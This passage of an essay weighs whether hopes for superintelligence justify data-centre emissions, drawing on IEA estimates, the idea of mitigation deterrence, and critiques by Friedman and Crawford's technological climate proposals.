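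If emissions rise steadily between those two figures, data centres will emit about 3.4 billion tonnes over ten years. That is about four weeks of current global emissions, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.0015 degrees. If a successful superintelligence would save 100 billion tonnes, a 3.4 percent chance of success would justify those emissions. On these figures, Schmidt has a good case against limiting AI on climate grounds, although data centres can still cause serious problems for local grids.

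Even without superintelligence, existing AI systems might save more emissions than data centres produce. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that they could save 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, about three times what data centres would emit even in the agency's high-growth case. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives this as around 5 percent of energy-related emissions. Much of the saving would come from ordinary improvements, such as better control of heating and cooling, which can save about 10 percent of the energy used in suitable buildings. The estimate excludes breakthroughs, so it doesn't cover fusion.

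It also assumes that companies everywhere adopt these tools. In a passage that illuminem quotes, the agency warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure this and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Its 2026 estimate is that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 percent of what the world's consumers use, but this too depends on deployment scaling up (Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*).

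Bill Gates was far more confident in 2024. He said data centres would add 6 percent to energy demand at most, and probably 2 to 2.5 percent, and that AI would "certainly" bring about a reduction of more than 6 percent, according to ITPro's *Google: we need more energy for AI*. He may be right that the reduction will exceed the added demand, but the agency's figures show only that the savings are possible.

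Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk think both sides pay too much attention to data centres. In their climate model, AI's own energy use adds about 0.1 degrees by 2100. That corresponds to some 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 3 billion a year on average, so they must expect AI to grow far beyond the agency's figures for 2035. Economic growth has a larger effect. If AI makes the world economy 25 percent bigger, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees, because richer people buy more things and travel more.

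This result depends on how much carbon dioxide each extra dollar of output adds. If AI also made clean power cheaper than fossil power everywhere, a richer world might emit less. But companies are already pursuing the commercial success that would bring growth, while cheap clean power is still a hope. Sterman and Turliuk conclude that governments need a carbon price and other policies either way, and that with these policies the world could still keep warming below 2 degrees.

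Governments can also limit AI's emissions without limiting AI very much. Sterman describes a technology company that claimed its data centre would be carbon-free because it would buy power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more than before, so other customers had to get their electricity from other sources on the grid, mostly coal and gas. Governments could prevent this by requiring data centres to pay for new clean supply. Schmidt's proposal that data centres bring their own power would still let them build a gas plant next door.

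### Do promises weaken present efforts?

If hope of an AI solution led governments to postpone their climate programmes by one year, the world would emit an extra 43 billion tonnes, nearly 13 times what data centres would emit in the ten years above. The political effect of that hope could therefore matter much more than the electricity AI uses.

Researchers call this effect mitigation deterrence. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued that since 1992 each new way of setting climate targets had come with new technological promises, such as carbon capture and later carbon removal, and that these promises had repeatedly made it easier to put off cutting emissions. In a separate paper that year, McLaren estimated that relying on carbon removal could add 1.4°C of warming in the worst case. The history is plausible, but it can't show what governments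 would have done without the promises. Some might have delayed anyway and justified it differently.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether learning about a possible technical solution makes people less willing to cut emissions. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues had 984 American adults read about different ways to remove carbon dioxide. Reading about direct air capture made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. Reading about replanting forests did not have this effect. Christine Merk and colleagues found the opposite in Germany in 2016. They told some of their more than 650 participants about cooling the planet with reflective particles, then let everyone spend money on reducing emissions. The participants who knew about the particles spent more, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

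Neither experiment tested a promise about AI, which may alarm people less than a proposal to put particles in the stratosphere. Both also measured the reactions of ordinary people, while the worry is mainly about ministers and companies that would save money by delaying. A minister who wants to postpone an unpopular carbon tax could use Schmidt's argument even if she doesn't believe it.

The promise also has no deadline after which it counts as broken. Tech Policy Press complains that if superintelligence doesn't appear in 18 months, believers will still argue that society isn't organized to solve problems like climate change and so should bet on AI.

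### Is will the only thing missing?

In 2024, Temple objected to the idea that AI's electricity use hardly matters now because AI will make clean power abundant later. He argued that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries are already enough to clean up electricity, yet fossil fuels still generated 60 percent of it in the United States. Become Climate Activist's *AI and climate change* quotes him calling this "a regulatory failure as much as a technological one". His argument is strongest for electricity, the sector it addresses. Steel and cement makers and cattle farmers have fewer good options, so better technology would help them more.

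In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, imagines that people spend $15 trillion to build a superintelligence by 2035 and ask it how to save the climate. It tells them to decarbonize, as their own researchers had years before. He concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower, not information, and recommends a carbon tax and a modern grid.

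The superintelligence in Friedman's argument only gives advice, which makes his case too easy. Optimists expect it to design cheaper equipment, and how much willpower people need depends on the price. A country that won't spend $6 trillion might well spend $600 billion. Friedman also admits that American politics makes both a carbon tax and a new grid difficult, which is close to Schmidt's point that people aren't organized to do it. But politics can also block a fusion plant or a pipeline, so this difficulty counts against both plans, though Friedman's at least uses equipment that people can order today.

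### Technology without waiting

Jason Crawford argues for solving climate change through technology and industry, and his case doesn't depend on superintelligence. In his essay for The Roots of Progress, he says people should aim to control the climate, as they control the temperature of a room, rather than just stop changing it. He would combine clean energy with several ways to remove carbon dioxide, and reflect a little more sunlight back into space while these slower methods grow.

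His favourite removal method is to grind up olivine, a common mineral that reacts with carbon dioxide, and spread it in shallow seas. He estimates this would cost around $10 a tonne, which would cut the bill for twenty years of waiting from $87 trillion to $9 trillion. However, a tonne of olivine captures only 1.25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take 8 billion tonnes of finely ground rock, nearly as much as all the coal the world mines each year. Scientists also don't know how fast the powder would dissolve in real seawater, and paper estimates like this one have been far too low for air capture.

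Reflecting sunlight looks cheaper still. Crawford calculates that one gram of sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, and that balloons might deliver it for 35 cents a kilogram. At that price, offsetting 866 billion tonnes would cost about $300 million a year. But people would have to keep paying as long as the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, possibly for centuries, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Countries would also have to agree on a temperature, a problem Crawford acknowledges but doesn't solve.

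Crawford rejects the worry that such methods would make people complacent, comparing it to opposing seat belts because drivers might become less careful. That is a good reply to anyone who would ban research, since seat belts can save lives even if some drivers speed up. But it doesn't support the broad version of Schmidt's bet, which is like speeding up because you expect someone to invent the seat belt before you crash.

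Governments can fund research and build with existing technology at the same time, because research costs much less than construction. By mid-2025, private fusion companies had raised a little under $10 billion. If the world invested $6 trillion a year in climate measures, it would spend that much in about 14 hours. Research and construction compete for some resources, such as grid connections and skilled workers, but a government rarely has to cancel a wind farm to pay for a fusion laboratory.

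Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, asked Congress both to make fusion a national priority and to build many more high-capacity power lines and much more energy storage. He told the committee the same day that he was investing in fusion himself, but that it would not arrive soon enough for the data centres.
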